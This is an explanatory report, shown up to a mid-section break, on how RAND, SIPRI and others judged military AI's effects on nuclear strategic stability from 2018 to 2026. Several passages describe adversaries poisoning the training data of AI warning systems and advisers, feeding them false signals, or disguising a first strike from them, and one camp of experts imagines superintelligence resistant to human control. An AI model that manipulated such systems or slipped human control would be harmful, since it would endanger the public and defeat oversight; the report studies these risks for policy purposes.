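# How published studies judge AI's effects on strategic stability, 2018 to 2026

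## What strategic stability means and how AI uses are sorted by it

Strategic stability is a situation in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or race for new arms. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s while trying to decide which weapons and procedures made nuclear war less likely. Since 2018, research institutes and scholars have applied it to artificial intelligence by judging whether particular military uses of AI, such as tracking submarines or advising a commander, make nuclear war or a dangerous crisis more or less likely. In this report, an application is one such use, and a framework is a published scheme that sorts applications in this way.

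Most frameworks come from policy institutes and are meant for governments deciding what to buy, restrict and negotiate over. The main publishers are the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI); the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington; and the Brookings Institution, working with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chinese scholars have also published assessments. None of these writers has had much direct evidence. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that militaries are too early in bringing AI into nuclear forces for an empirical assessment. The frameworks therefore rely on deterrence theory, Cold War history and expert opinion.

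### Three kinds of stability

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, distinguishes kinds of strategic stability by time scale. First-strike stability exists when no state expects to gain from an attack out of the blue, because retaliation would be devastating. Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, is under pressure to escalate or strike early. Arms race stability exists when neither side in a longer competition sees an advantage it must hurry to gain or match.

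*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), SIPRI's main study of the subject, defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Under Horowitz's broader definition, war can still happen in a stable situation, but only because someone deliberately chose it. An AI application that made unintended conventional clashes more likely without changing nuclear incentives would be destabilizing under Horowitz's definition but roughly neutral under SIPRI's.

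The three kinds of stability can also conflict. Suppose a state sets its missiles to launch automatically when sensors detect a nuclear attack. A rival planning a surprise strike would gain nothing by killing the leadership, so the threat of retaliation is very credible and first-strike stability improves. But in a crisis, when both sides are moving nuclear forces to send signals, a sensor error could trigger a launch and start a war that no leader chose. Geist and Lohn describe large automatic retaliation as ideal for first-strike stability but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

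### Forces, command systems and routes to escalation

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that merely owning the weapons is not enough. The superpowers protected their forces by spreading them among bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and by hardening the silos or making the launchers mobile. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems, with nuclear or conventional weapons, to defeat these protections. Geist and Lohn consider conventional counterforce especially destabilizing because a leader can threaten it far more believably than a nuclear strike.

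The command systems, known as NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), are the people and equipment that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry launch orders. In the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited*, the equipment includes early-warning satellites and radars, communications satellites and ground stations, launch facilities and national command centers. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that rivals have reason to break into such networks for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. A state that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell which purpose the intrusion serves.

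Entanglement adds to this difficulty. Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, command links or launchers, so an attack on one threatens the other. A country might blind a satellite to win a regional conventional war, and its opponent might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when an intended act crosses a rival's threshold without the actor realizing it. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction or an unauthorized act. Deliberate escalation is a choice, but it can be driven by fear, as when a government strikes because it believes its enemy is about to.

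### The first-strike calculation

The logic of that frightened choice fits in one line of algebra. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared a state's two options, striking now or waiting. In a simplified version, let S be the loss the state expects if it strikes first, mostly from the retaliation of whatever weapons survive. Let W be its loss if the rival strikes first, and p the chance, as the state sees it, that the rival will do so. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected loss of p × W. Striking first looks better when

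S < p × W, or equivalently p > S/W.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". With invented values of W = 100 and S = 80, the threshold is 0.8, so the state prefers to wait unless it thinks an attack is at least 80 percent likely. Suppose the state then acquires AI tracking good enough to find most of the rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Fewer of the rival's weapons would survive to retaliate, so S falls to 30 and the threshold falls to 0.3.

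The rival's threshold falls too, although it has bought nothing. Its S stays at 80, because the tracking state's forces are as safe as before. But if struck first, it would now lose most of its deterrent as well as its cities. If that raises its W from 100 to 160, its threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Both governments would now strike first at a lower perceived risk of attack. Ellsberg found this double effect in a proposal of the time to station unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to retaliation, since a Soviet first strike could destroy them, but a good deal to an American first strike. Ellsberg favored making retaliatory forces harder to destroy without making them much better at striking first. Once S equals W, the threshold reaches 1, and a state would rather wait even if it were certain of being attacked.

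Ellsberg's full version includes the loss N that the state expects even without nuclear war, which makes the threshold (S − N)/(W − N). If a country is losing a conventional war badly enough to put N at 50, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6 with no change in anyone's nuclear forces. This is one reason the frameworks cover conventional uses of AI.

At RAND, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) later applied a related calculus to the actual superpower arsenals in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. They compared how badly a side would fare by striking first with how badly it might fare by waiting, and found no undue instability in the forces of the day. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more.

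Nobody can measure p in this formula, and leaders in a crisis may act out of desperation or fatalism without calculating anything. Ellsberg saw the formula as a way to ask useful questions and did not expect it to provide answers.

### Four channels for an AI application

Used this way, the formula separates the main ways an application can affect stability. Tracking affects it through the survivability of forces, which determines S and W. AI can also increase stability through survivability. Boulanin and colleagues note that a dominant power could use AI to further weaken a weaker country's deterrent, while a weaker country that used AI to improve its own forces might restore the balance. Whether an application is judged stabilizing may therefore depend on which country has it.

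A state's beliefs about its rival's intentions affect p. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how a small initial fear can multiply. Each side fears attack, knows that the other fears it too, and so has more reason to expect one. Beliefs about capabilities add to this fear, whether or not they are accurate. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilizing if rivals merely think it works. Boulanin and colleagues argue that even an adversary's investment in non-nuclear AI could make a state fear for its future second-strike capability.

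Time to decide, which has no symbol of its own, affects how well a government can estimate p before it must act. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), warn that non-nuclear military AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and so make miscalculation more likely. Horowitz adds that a state afraid of losing a very fast conventional war might adopt riskier launch rules in advance, such as firing on warning, before any warhead lands, or letting commanders launch without a fresh order.

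An accident can bypass the calculation, as when a weapon malfunctions and fires, or enter it as a false warning that raises p for a few minutes. How much harm a false warning does depends on how survivable forces are. Suppose one briefly convinces a government that the chance of attack is 0.4. With the invented figures above, a state with a threshold of 0.8 keeps waiting, while one with a threshold of 0.3 has a reason to launch. Ellsberg similarly argued that vulnerable American forces could make a Soviet strike look rational on the kind of ambiguous signal that any warning system occasionally produces.

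A single AI application can both strengthen and weaken stability, through different channels or even the same one. Machine learning in early warning might detect signs of an attack sooner and give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train it largely on simulated data, because no large record of real nuclear attacks exists, and an adversary might feed it false signals. Decision-support systems, which describe a situation or recommend actions to a human decision-maker, can also have opposing effects. Geist and Lohn accept that a proven AI adviser could reduce human error and miscalculation, but many of the experts they consulted worried that an enemy could hack it, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker toward acting.

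Missile defense posed a similar problem much earlier. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a modest system could stop accidental and unauthorized launches without harming first-strike stability, whereas a strong one would undermine it. The effect therefore depended on the amount of defense as well as the type. A framework that labels each application either stabilizing or destabilizing has to leave out that kind of detail.

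### The 1983 false alarm and Perimetr

Automation in nuclear forces is much older than machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when both superpowers wanted computers to pass on radar warnings faster to give leaders more time. Two Soviet cases recur throughout the literature on AI.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the other available information with his team but could not establish whether the alarm was real. He reported it as false because he knew the system had technical weaknesses and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm,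 nuclear danger* that the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe at the time, so a Soviet officer had reason to start with a higher estimate of the probability of an attack than usual.

How close the alarm came to causing a war is disputed. Several levels of command stood above Petrov, and according to one reconstruction of Soviet planning, the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its soil. The case is weaker evidence that Petrov prevented a nuclear war than that automated warning systems fail in unforeseen ways and that a skeptical human can catch the failure.

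Humans don't always catch a false alarm quickly either. On June 3, 1980, a faulty 47-cent chip made displays at American command posts show first two and then 200 incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the incident in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The operators could see direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, and the air defense headquarters reported within minutes that no sensor had detected anything. The alert still lasted 33 minutes and reached the conference level just below the one that includes the president. Three days later the false readings came back, and crews returned to their aircraft. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little when procedures assume that an attack may come at any minute, and he suspects that an AI-generated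 assessment screen would be harder to question than a row of numbers.

Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, took automation further. The Soviet Union deployed it in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. In Boulanin and colleagues' account, someone first had to switch the system on. It then looked for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found any, it checked the communications link to the General Staff. The system did nothing if the link worked, since that meant the commanders were alive, but otherwise it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Rockets would then fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order to the missiles below.

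Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker decided. Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, described a small team carrying out mechanical procedures in an otherwise fully automated system. Geist and Lohn, relying on later research, report that Soviet leaders seem to have rejected a fully automatic version in favor of one that always required a human. Given the events of June 1980, the difference looks smaller, since a junior officer following a checklist, cut off from every superior, might not be much of a safeguard.

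The Soviet government kept Perimetr secret, so it could not have deterred American planners who didn't know about it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), argued that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, who had less need to fire within ten minutes on an unconfirmed radar report if they trusted that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. He thought the system had made the world safer overall. Blair was more worried about accidents. He thought the risk of a mistaken launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a nuclear crisis, which is also when someone would have turned the system on. Perimetr may well have both given Soviet leaders more time to decide and added a new way for a war to start by accident. It is hard to say which effect was larger, because specialists still disagree about how the system worked and, as Horowitz notes,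 about whether it was ever fully deployed.

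## 2018 to 2020: RAND's expert workshops and first assessment

In 2017, RAND brought experts together to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to RAND's announcement of the results, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), they thought AI was more likely to encourage people to take terrible risks. They were not much worried about a new version of Perimetr, the Soviet semi-automatic nuclear launch system. Edward Geist, a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote the paper. They also wrote a shorter version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), which warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon.

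### Three workshops and a horizon of 2040

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on May 1, 2017, to imagine the conflicts in which AI might matter. RAND gave them four scenarios. In the first, the New START treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons collapses, and Russia gains a significant nuclear lead by the early 2030s. In the second, China builds up to parity with both countries. In the third, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to drive back an Indian invasion. In the fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China. RAND started from geopolitics because it considered the future balance of power easier to predict than the future of AI.

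Nineteen people met in San Francisco on May 25, including prominent AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts from the national laboratories. They discussed whether AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces and whether it should advise leaders in a nuclear crisis. On June 9, another 15 people met in Arlington, Virginia, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department. They considered what governments could do about the problems raised so far. Most doubted that arms control could work for AI itself, and some thought it would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers.

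Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how, even within the same profession. The paper reports their informed opinions anonymously, without votes or probabilities. Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers who attended were more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the paper may overstate the risk and underrepresent the view that AI would change little.

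The paper describes four paths for AI. Progress might plateau once the techniques of the time matured. It might continue in small steps that add up to large advances over two decades. It might jump suddenly, for example if a program that rewrites itself kept improving until it reached the limits of its hardware, though it would still be worse than humans in some respects. Or it might produce superintelligence, meaning machines so capable that people could not hope to match them.

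Geist and Lohn set aside the two extremes. A plateau would probably leave the nuclear balance largely unchanged, although a late one might come after AI had already caused trouble. A superintelligence would either save or destroy humanity, and nuclear strategy would hardly matter in either case. The two middle paths have similar implications for nuclear security, because both lead to machines that are better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and still prone to mistakes.

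### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

The experts disagreed most about what such fallible but powerful machines would do to nuclear deterrence. Geist and Lohn sorted them into three camps.

| Camp | AI that tracks missile launchers | AI that advises on escalation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Too little data and too many decoys, even in 2040 | Too broad a problem for anything short of general, human-level intelligence | Unlikely, but probably safer than humans |
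| Alarmists | Dangerous even if it barely works, because a frightened rival might strike first or build more weapons | Should have no part in nuclear decisions | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
| Subversionists | The hunted side can fool it and so regain confidence in its forces | An enemy can fool it, perhaps well enough to disguise a first strike | Resistant to both subversion and human control |

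Complacents tended to focus on technology more than strategy. Some Alarmists had seen earlier attempts to write algorithms for related military tasks, and the results had discouraged them. The two camps contradict each other less than their names suggest, because Complacents were predicting what machines would be able to do, while Alarmists were mostly predicting how governments would react. A tracking system could fail as Complacents expected and still frighten a rival into the behavior Alarmists feared.

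Subversionists relied on laboratory demonstrations that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an AI system classify it as almost anything the attacker chose. Such deception can help stability by letting a state hide its missiles from an enemy's AI and so keep its deterrent, but it may also tempt a state to launch an attack that it can hide from an enemy's warning system.

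### Tracking missile launchers

Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail. To threaten these missiles, an enemy must know where they are or blanket their patrol areas with nuclear warheads. The United States was already interested in automating the search in the late 1980s, when a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use expert systems, the AI technology of the day, to turn reconnaissance of Soviet mobile missiles into strike plans for bombers. Russian worries about such a system therefore had some basis.

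Better AI could combine data from many sensors and recognize launchers in it, but an attacker would still have to hit the launchers, which can drive away while a warhead is in flight. In an unpublished RAND model that Geist and Lohn cite, destroying one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads fired from a submarine ten minutes' flight away. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough from close by, and conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away.

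An attacker would therefore have to base its forces near the launchers, and each opportunity to strike would last only minutes. This is bad for crisis stability because the attacker would feel pressure to strike while it could, and the defender, watching such forces gather around its borders, might decide that it had to use its missiles or lose them. But rivals could agree to keep these weapons a certain distance away, and the workshop participants thought governments could monitor sensor platforms even if AI itself proved hard to control.

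The San Francisco groups disagreed about whether tracking would work. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it would. The other included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. That group thought most machine learning was inherently open to manipulation, so the side being tracked could always find ways to hide.

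Better surveillance might help stability. If neither side could prepare an attack in secret, both would have less reason to fear one. Allies would be easier to reassure, and a country like the United States might manage with fewer weapons. Geist and Lohn say these benefits would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems, conditions that few nuclear rivals come close to meeting.

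### AI as an adviser

Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to let AI control its launchers directly, and expected AI to influence nuclear decisions by giving advice. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the world champion at the board game Go, and its developers were moving on to StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage an army and its supplies. Geist and Lohn reasoned that by 2040 AI might play parts of a military wargame better than any human, and that commanders who had seen this would probably trust its suggestions at least as much as a human adviser's. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders accepting such advice about nuclear war, while others easily could. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea.

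Success in wargames would not prove that an AI adviser's advice was sound. Like an AI warning system, the adviser would have no real examples to learn from, though human advisers have the same problem. Nuclear advice also differs from most everyday uses of AI because an enemy wants the system to fail. The enemy could act in peacetime to teach the AI false precedents. It could later trick the finished system, without access to it, by moving forces in a particular pattern or releasing statements in a particular order. At worst, an enemy might attempt a first strike because it thought it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless.

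The argument for an AI adviser depends on timing. Participants agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. If the technology matured in peacetime, the adviser might eventually make fewer mistakes than people do. More reliable warning systems could also make a government prepared to launch under attack less likely to respond to a false alarm.

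The boldest proposal was for a state to share its adviser's algorithm with its rival. Each government would then know what could lead the other's system to recommend escalation, which might make miscalculation nearly impossible. The rival could study the algorithm for weaknesses, but Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume an enemy will obtain it anyway and make it secure even then. Securing the algorithm doesn't solve another problem they raise, that a rival who knew the exact threshold for escalation could safely provoke the state right up to it.

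### When belief is enough

The paper's central claim is that a capability can be destabilizing even if it doesn't work, as long as rivals believe it does. Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than an effective one.

In Ellsberg's first-strike calculation, with the invented values used earlier, a state's threshold for striking first is a 0.8 chance of being attacked. The threshold falls to 0.5 if the state believes its rival has a working tracking system, even if the system does not work. The state also has reason to think an attack more likely, because it assumes the rival has less retaliation to fear.

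If the rival knows the truth, its threshold stays at 0.8. If it has fooled itself, it expects to lose only 30 by striking first, instead of 80, so its threshold drops to 0.3. If it then strikes, it will still lose the full 80. This is probably the best reason to consider a nearly effective system worse than an effective one.

Belief in a rival's tracking system does much less harm when a state also trusts its own decoys and other countermeasures. The argument therefore depends on governments both doubting their own ability to hide and believing in the enemy's ability to search. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian military writers do tend to assume the worst about American capabilities.

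Their most prominent evidence is a Russian weapon called Status-6, now better known as Poseidon. In November 2015, Russian television cameras lingered on a briefing slide for President Vladimir Putin showing an enormous nuclear-powered torpedo with a thermonuclear warhead and a range of up to 10,000 kilometers. Most Western observers thought the leak was intentional. After an American first strike, submarines in the Arctic would release the drone to cross the ocean and destroy part of the American coast. Because communication underwater is difficult, the drone would have to evade defenses on its own.

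Geist and Lohn interpret Status-6 as a response to Russian leaders' fear that American precision weapons and missile defenses were undermining their ability to retaliate. On this reading, Russia could not match those systems, so it turned to something unprecedented. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) make the general point in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive autonomous systems may look. They also warn that an uncrewed nuclear vehicle could slip out of control or be hacked.

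Status-6 is weak evidence about AI. The claim that it uses AI comes from Russian press reports, and the fears behind it had more to do with missile defense and precision weapons than with AI, which appears mainly as part of Russia's response. Putin promised an "asymmetric" answer to American missile defense in 2012, and the Soviet Union had planned one in the 1980s. Burgess Laird, a RAND researcher, suggests another motive in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Laird treats the nuclear "superweapons" that Putin unveiled in March 2018 as an example of Russia's usual practice of offsetting American technology with nuclear weapons, which is comparatively cheap.

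Status-6 isn't clearly destabilizing either, because a weapon that guarantees retaliation gives an enemy less reason to strike first. Western observers nevertheless saw it as a doomsday machine, which suggests that rivals can misread even a defensive response.

Another Russian weapon in the paper, the Sarmat missile, supports the claim better. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it seems to have changed its mind because it worried about whether the mobile missiles would survive. Sarmat sits in a silo and carries several warheads that can each hit a different target, which makes it useful for a surprise attack and also a tempting target for one. Because it would probably not survive a strike without special defenses, Russia has a stronger incentive to launch on warning. Russia's fear that its mobile missiles could be tracked, justified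 or not, appears to have led it to a more dangerous posture.

Both weapons are evidence about arms races, because fear shaped what a country built over many years. The paper has no example of a government moving closer to a nuclear strike in a crisis because it overestimated a rival's AI, so that part of the argument still depends on theory.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), RAND turned to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once activated. This exploratory study used a wargame to examine whether decisions made at machine speed could lead conventional crises to escalate just as fast. Lead author Yuna Wong described the setting in an interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying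 to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems.

The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much, but the fighting escalated until people died. Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that." The machines escalated in ways the players neither expected nor could manage, and the study attributes some of this inadvertent escalation to the autonomous systems' speed.

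Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them kills people. But replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily make a commitment to an ally look weaker.

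These findings come from one game. People also escalate in wargames without autonomous systems, so a single run cannot show how much the systems contributed to the escalation. A different scenario or group of players might have produced a different result. Wong and colleagues recommended more games at both the operational and strategic levels.

The game did not address nuclear questions, but Laird, a contributor to the study, discussed them in the commentary on Russia. A government afraid of losing a war at machine speed might strike first or turn to nuclear weapons. Fighting might also move faster than political decisions, leaving no time for diplomacy. An autonomous system programmed to exploit every opening might treat an enemy's restraint as a chance to attack.

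Laird was most concerned about how Russia would interpret a conventional campaign. In a hypothetical war in the Baltics around 2030, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive out a Russian invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of systems, so Moscow might mistake the attacks for the start of a campaign to disarm it and consider using nuclear weapons while it still could. The wargame did not test this version of the perception argument, which uses entanglement to give a more concrete reason for the mistake.

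### The Air Force study

Stability was a smaller part of RAND's other 2020 report, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), which examined the ethics of military AI for the US Air Force. The team, which included Lohn, did the research between October 2017 and September 2018, in the same period as the workshops. They interviewed 29 experts and surveyed about 2,500 Americans.

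The report divides the risks of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic ones. Effects on strategic stability are one of four strategic risks, alongside lower thresholds for war, difficulty managing escalation, and proliferation. Morgan and colleagues worried that software advising a commander might recommend actions without accounting for an enemy's escalation thresholds. They expected China and Russia to share this concern, perhaps more strongly than other countries, because both emphasize centralized control.

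They also feared a "race to the bottom" in which countries field systems before making them safe. Yet they told the Air Force that declining to compete would be unacceptable, and that American forces should be able to match an enemy that used fully autonomous weapons. They proposed to limit the danger through human control and through confidence-building measures with China and Russia. Those steps might prevent some accidents but would do little to slow a race that the researchers otherwise encouraged the United States to win.

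### The 2018 assumptions in 2026

Geist and Lohn's date of 2040 for an AI adviser now looks much too late. Researchers already have language models play nuclear crisis games. In one set, described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the models tended to choose ways out of the crisis until the designers told one side to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates frontier models on decisions about escalation, proliferation and arms control.

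The 2018 paper focused on systems like AlphaGo, which engineers had built to win particular games. Today's models are general-purpose and can discuss a nuclear crisis even though nobody designed them for it. The Complacents thought that useful advice on escalation would require something close to general intelligence. They may have been right about that, but they were wrong to treat it as a reason for calm. AI progress did not plateau, and the paper's middle case, in which machines outperform people at many tasks but still make serious mistakes, describes 2026 fairly well.

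The paper's decision to set superintelligence aside now looks like its weakest. Geist and Lohn considered what would happen once superintelligence existed, but not the earlier period when a government might believe that a rival was close to building it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that capable states would threaten to sabotage such a project before it could succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja defended this argument against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). In this period too, a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could be dangerous, long before any superintelligence exists.

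The question of tracking is less settled. A later RAND report, Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, counts hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and gives only a preliminary assessment of how AI will affect them.

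## 2019 and 2020: SIPRI's lists of stabilizing and destabilizing uses

RAND had held its workshops in the United States, but SIPRI also held them abroad, as part of a two-year project to find out whether AI would affect different nuclear rivalries differently. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the project. Boulanin and colleagues drew on regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and on a fourth in New York that brought the regions together. The participants included Russians, Chinese, Indians, Pakistanis, Americans and Europeans.

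SIPRI first published three volumes of essays under the title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. In the Euro-Atlantic volume (2019), Boulanin, Amadae, Avin and 11 other experts wrote about subjects such as Cold War automation, autonomy in Russian nuclear forces and uncrewed combat aircraft. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume, published the same year. Petr Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume (2020), which includes essays on India's reasons for bringing AI into its armed forces and on AI in Russian strategic weapons.

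Saalman and Topychkanov then wrote the June 2020 final report with Vincent Boulanin, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson. They found the existing literature too Western and too abstract, and they expected AI's effect on stability to vary by region. They used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, and autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. They left out artificial general intelligence, which they expected to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future.

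### Five stabilizing uses

Boulanin and colleagues listed five uses of AI that could increase a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate or otherwise make relations between nuclear powers safer.

Early warning and surveillance come first on the list. Machine learning could let a drone recognize a suspicious situation, such as an unusual movement of troops, without human help, and could find connections across large collections of intelligence. Uncrewed vehicles can carry sensors into places too dangerous for a crew and keep them there for days or even months. Leaders would get more information sooner and might have longer to decide.

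AI could also protect and maintain nuclear forces. It can detect previously unknown malicious software and predict which parts are about to fail. Russia already sends drones and armed ground robots to guard its mobile Yars missiles against saboteurs. But a country can also use the machine learning that protects its own command network to search for undiscovered flaws in another country's network.

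More survivable delivery systems, such as hypersonic weapons and uncrewed submarines, would make retaliation more certain. Uncrewed craft can stay out much longer than crewed ones; in 2018 a solar-powered Airbus drone flew for 26 days. Unlike a ballistic missile, a drone can also turn back, so a leader could send one on patrol in a crisis without committing to an attack.

Simulations could help leaders rehearse a crisis. The report's example is SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, that records how players behave when they have weapons such as low-yield, high-precision nuclear warheads. But people playing online risk nothing, so their choices are a poor guide to what a frightened government would do.

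The last stabilizing use is checking compliance with arms control treaties. Image recognition and commercial satellites could let small states and private groups do work that once required a superpower's resources. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban has been working toward using machine learning in its detection network. But it is unclear what data to train such systems on, and a cheating state could feed them false data. Even if a system is accurate, it might be hard to convince anyone of its findings, because nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its conclusions.

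### Four destabilizing uses

The other list contains four uses, most of which could make a rival doubt its own deterrent.

Remote sensing threatens missile submarines, which are the most survivable nuclear forces because they are hard to find. Some analysts feared that large numbers of cheap uncrewed vessels would track them. Boulanin and colleagues noted that naval specialists were very skeptical about this in the open ocean, but they saw a more realistic danger at chokepoints that submarines must pass through to reach their patrol areas. Sensors there would worry China, France, India and Britain most, since each has only a few missile submarines.

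AI could also improve conventional strikes on nuclear forces. Better guidance would help missiles get through defenses, autonomy would help stealthy drones and hypersonic gliders reach their targets, and cyberattacks might disable missiles before launch. A country that could not match these weapons or defend against them might expand its nuclear arsenal instead. Chinese and Russian experts were especially concerned about this link between conventional and nuclear forces.

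Missile defense and area denial, meaning weapons that keep an enemy out of a region, can be destabilizing even though they are defensive. If a state no longer expects its conventional forces to get through, it may be tempted to put low-yield nuclear warheads on weapons that can. The report links this reasoning to the low-yield warheads the United States put on submarine missiles, and describes Russian and Chinese work on underwater drones and hypersonic gliders as a response to American missile defense. AI had little to do with starting any of these programs, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for a claim about AI.

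Autonomous nuclear delivery poses a different danger because, with nobody on board or in direct control, a malfunction, a hacker or a false signal could lead to accidental nuclear use. American commanders had repeatedly rejected putting nuclear weapons on autonomous vehicles. A country less sure of its deterrent might accept the risk, as Russia appeared to have done with its Poseidon torpedo.

### Uses that belong on both lists

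Surveillance appears on both lists, and so do hypersonic weapons and uncrewed nuclear delivery.

The effect of surveillance depends largely on what the sensors are looking for. A drone that follows a rival's submarines threatens its ability to retaliate, while a radar that watches for missiles in flight does not. Many sensors have both threatening and non-threatening uses. For example, a satellite that counts missile launchers to verify a treaty also shows an attacker where they are.

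Uncrewed delivery could both strengthen deterrence and increase the risk of an accident. An uncrewed submarine might survive a surprise attack, but its operators might also lose control of it. An analyst has to decide which effect is larger before listing uncrewed delivery as stabilizing or destabilizing, and Boulanin and colleagues offered no way to measure either effect.

According to SIPRI, using AI to improve nuclear forces may reduce stability if a dominant power does it and increase stability if a weaker one does. If rivals are already roughly equal, AI could help both by reinforcing their acceptance that neither can escape retaliation.

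Ellsberg's first-strike calculation shows when this rule works. Here, the dominant state is the one that can track its rival's forces. In the earlier example, tracking lowered that state's threshold for striking first to 30 percent and its rival's to 50 percent. If the weaker state then uses AI to hide its forces again, both thresholds return to 80 percent. If the dominant state instead uses AI to hide its own forces, which were already safe, the thresholds hardly change.

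Under this rule, an improvement's effect therefore depends on what it does as well as who makes it. A dominant power causes harm by getting better at destroying or intercepting the other side's weapons, while a weaker power helps by getting better at protecting its own. A weaker power that learned to track its rival's submarines would make both sides less secure.

The rule is also hard to apply to more than two countries, as Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged. India is weaker than China and stronger than Pakistan, so an Indian improvement could stabilize one relationship and destabilize the other. This problem is plausible because India's army chief had already argued that the country must keep up with Chinese spending on AI.

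### Reactions before anyone fields the technology

Boulanin and colleagues thought that military use of the latest advances in AI was many years, perhaps decades, away, but that fear of them could do damage much sooner. Because AI is mostly software, a government cannot count algorithms as it counts missiles, and a remotely controlled drone may look identical to an autonomous one. The government may therefore react to a rival's budgets and speeches. They listed five ways it might do so.

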